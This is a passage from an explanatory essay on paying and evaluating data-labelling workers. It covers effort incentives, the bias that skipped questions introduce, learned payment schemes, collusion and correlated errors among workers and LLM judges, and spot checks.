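Even a correct estimate of accuracy describes how a worker behaved under one payment rule. The worker who needed a 41-cent bonus to be careful is 90% accurate with the bonus and 50% accurate under a flat fee with guaranteed approval. If the company measures her accuracy in a trial with the bonus and then drops the bonus, it should lower its estimate of the accuracy of a majority vote among three such workers from 97.2% to 50%.

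Hu and colleagues write accuracy in a way that makes this explicit. If careless work is a coin flip, their formula simplifies to

accuracy = ½ + e(2h − 1)(H − ½)

where e is the share of questions on which the worker makes an effort, h is the probability that she reports truthfully, and H is her accuracy when she tries. An honest worker who is 90% accurate when she tries, but tries only half the time, has an accuracy of 70%. So does an honest worker who always tries and can do no better. The company's estimate is the same for both of them, but a larger bonus could raise the first worker to 90% and would do nothing for the second.

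Giving workers a model's suggestions changes the incentive again. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that when an AI system is already very reliable, paying people for accuracy gives them little reason to add effort. Suppose a model's labels are 95% accurate and careful checking raises this to 98%. If workers are paid for each right answer, checking earns them payment for three more right answers per 100 labels, compared with 40 more for a worker whose effort raises unaided accuracy from 50% to 90%. If the effort is the same in both cases, the company must pay about 13 times as much per right answer to make checking worthwhile. Accuracy figures from people who worked alone are therefore not a reliable guide to how people will perform when they review a model's labels.

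The same paper extends this argument to choosing which items to label. Statisticians often send workers the items whose labels would be most informative. This works well if label quality doesn't depend on the choice of items, but that choice may affect how much effort workers put in.

### Skipped questions are not a random sample

A skip button changes which answers the company sees, but many methods for combining labels treat missing labels as random. The theoretical analysis in *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on combining labels from many imperfect sources, assumes that a source is equally likely to label any item. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) lets that probability vary between items, but still assumes that each worker has a fixed accuracy on the items she labels.

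Under double-or-nothing, workers are supposed to skip the questions they are least likely to get right. In the earlier example, half the photographs are clear and half are foggy. Suppose workers are 95% accurate on the clear ones and 60% accurate on the foggy ones. With a threshold of two-thirds, a worker who knows her own accuracy skips every foggy photograph. The company correctly estimates that her answers are 95% accurate. If it then removes the skip button to get the missing labels, those labels will be 60% accurate.

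A further problem arises if some workers are overconfident and answer everything, because all the labels for foggy photographs then come from them. These workers are 77.5% accurate overall, and a company that applies this figure to every photograph will be 98% sure of a label when three of them agree on it. On a foggy photograph, three such workers who agree are right only 77% of the time. When everyone else skips a photograph, that is evidence that its labels are less reliable, but a method that ignores missing labels does not use this evidence.

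Adding "skipped" to each worker's table as another possible answer would only partly solve this. The Dawid–Skene model could then account for workers who skip bridges more often than other scenes. To account for workers who skip whatever is hard to see, it would also need a measure of each photograph's difficulty.

### Estimating behaviour and setting pay together

If accuracy depends on pay, it makes sense to estimate the two together, as Hu and colleagues propose. In each round, the requester announces how strongly payments will depend on estimated quality. After the workers label a set of questions, the requester estimates the true answers and each worker's accuracy, then pays each worker a base sum plus an amount proportional to how far her estimated accuracy exceeds one half. A learning program compares the estimated value of the labels with what they cost and chooses the payment for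 the next round. It needs no answer key and no prior knowledge of workers' effort costs.

This program learns from estimated accuracy, so an estimator that overrates poor labels would train it to pay for them. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the standard estimators with one that considers many possible sets of true answers instead of choosing a single best set. In their test with random labels, the new estimator had a much smaller bias.

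They then simulated ten workers who each labelled 100 questions a round for 28 rounds. Some simulated workers always maximised their payment. Others were more likely to make an effort when it paid better but did not always do so, and others gradually shifted towards whatever had paid well before. The table shows the requester's net benefit (higher is better).

| Simulated workers | Best fixed payment | Learned payment | Best payment plan found by exhaustive search |
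|---|---|---|---|
| Always maximise their payment | 27.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Usually choose what pays better | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Learn from past payments | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.5 |

For workers whose response to pay was stable, learning what to pay worked about as well as a well-chosen fixed payment. It helped considerably with workers who were still learning. Those workers may be the most realistic of the three types, given how players changed their strategies in the candy game.

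No real workers took part, however, and the program needed a lot of training. It found a good policy in fewer than 100 runs of 28 rounds each, and it trained for 500 runs before the final comparison. One run uses 28,000 labels, almost as many as the mapping company plans to buy for its whole job. A large labelling platform might be able to train such a program, but an ordinary requester could not.

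The new estimator still assumes that workers' errors are independent. If it gave workers 1 and 2 scores of about 0.85, as in the earlier example, and worker 3 a score of 0.61, workers 1 and 2 would each receive a quality payment about three times as large as worker 3's. Workers who noticed this would have a reason to share more answers.

Hu and colleagues include a defence against complete collusion. When everyone gives the same answer to all M questions, their estimate of each worker's accuracy is (M + 2)/(M + 3), or 98% for a batch of 50. The requester treats this as a warning and sets everyone's score to zero. But the threshold is so high that a group could probably avoid it by agreeing to mark a single photograph differently. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* looks instead for sudden jumps in estimated accuracy. A jump suggests collusion because workers usually respond more gradually to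 a change in pay. The paper's learning program gives extra weight to those moments.

### Models that allow for shared errors

The company could also stop assuming independence. If it knows that workers 1 and 2 share an office, it can use the method of Fu and colleagues to record the link and avoid any group of three that contains both. It would then estimate worker 1's accuracy from workers 3 and 4, and get 70%.

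Usually the company doesn't know which workers are linked. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that most successors to the Dawid–Skene model added details such as the difficulty of each question but still assumed independence. The paper uses the Ising model, borrowed from physics, to account for judges' tendency to vote alike.

*Max-MIG* (2019) instead uses the items themselves, here the photographs. In one of its examples, junior experts make the same mistakes because the same senior expert advised them. The method can handle such shared mistakes if the labels are related to the photographs only through the true answer. That condition would hold if workers copied one another's random slips, but not if fog misled all of them in the same photographs.

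Better worker models may improve the company's estimate of label accuracy more than they improve the labels themselves. In the example with workers 1 and 2, knowing about the shared source would lower the estimated accuracy of the labels on which they outvote worker 3 from 88% to 75%. It would not change any final label, because they are still slightly more likely to be right than she is in those cases. Evidence from language models also supports this view. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* finds that established methods of combining votes can't make up for correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues built a program that used 100 examples with trusted labels to choose between majority vote and more specialised rules. It chose majority vote on all eight new datasets.

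Knowing how far to trust agreement still helps the company decide when to stop asking for more opinions. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and the company asks reviewers who are 80% accurate to approve or reject it. If their errors are independent, five approvals in a row make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the label is right. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the reviewers share a bias that makes them approve the label whether or not it is right. The probability that it is right then rises to 84% after three approvals, but falls to 80% after five and 66% after ten, because a long run of approvals is evidence of the bias.

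Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a requester who ignores a bias shared by reviewers can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method tracks label correctness and shared bias together, then decides whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a fresh label, send the question to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced losses from errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced them by an average of 10.05%. These gains are modest, and the proof that the method makes the best decisions assumes that the requester already knows how likely each bias is and how strongly it affects reviewers.

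### Spot checks and repeated questions

For questions with a right answer, the company has a simpler remedy that needs no model of the workers. After the work is finished, it can choose some ordinary photographs at random and have a trusted person label them. Workers can't recognise these photographs while labelling, because nobody has chosen them yet.

With fifty such checks, the company would identify the worker who scored 79% on gold questions but was less accurate on other photographs. Her accuracy on the checked photographs would be about 55%, with a standard error of seven percentage points. The company can check the final labels in the same way. In the case of the shared source, it expected 88% of them to be right, but 75% were. A check of 200 labels has a standard error of about three points, so the company would almost certainly detect the overestimate, whatever its cause.

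A small check is much less useful for identifying which workers share a source. If workers are 95% accurate, each will make only about ten errors on 200 checked photographs, too few to measure the correlation between workers' errors precisely. The company would know that its labels were worse than expected but might not know which workers to stop paying.

For preference labels, repeated questions work better than an expert's spot checks for measuring a labeller's attention. Suppose a labeller pays attention to 80% of comparisons, and 70% of careful readers prefer the same answer in each one. According to the formulas in *How Humans Help LLMs* by Liu and colleagues, a company would need about 15,000 comparisons with an expert's labels to estimate her attention to within a standard error of five percentage points. If it showed her some comparisons twice instead, about 160 repeats would be enough,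 assuming an attentive labeller repeats her answer 99% of the time.

Repeated questions also avoid the distortion in the three-worker example, because the company compares a labeller's answers only with her own earlier ones. But the company can't detect a consistent shortcut this way, such as copying from a model that always gives the same reply.
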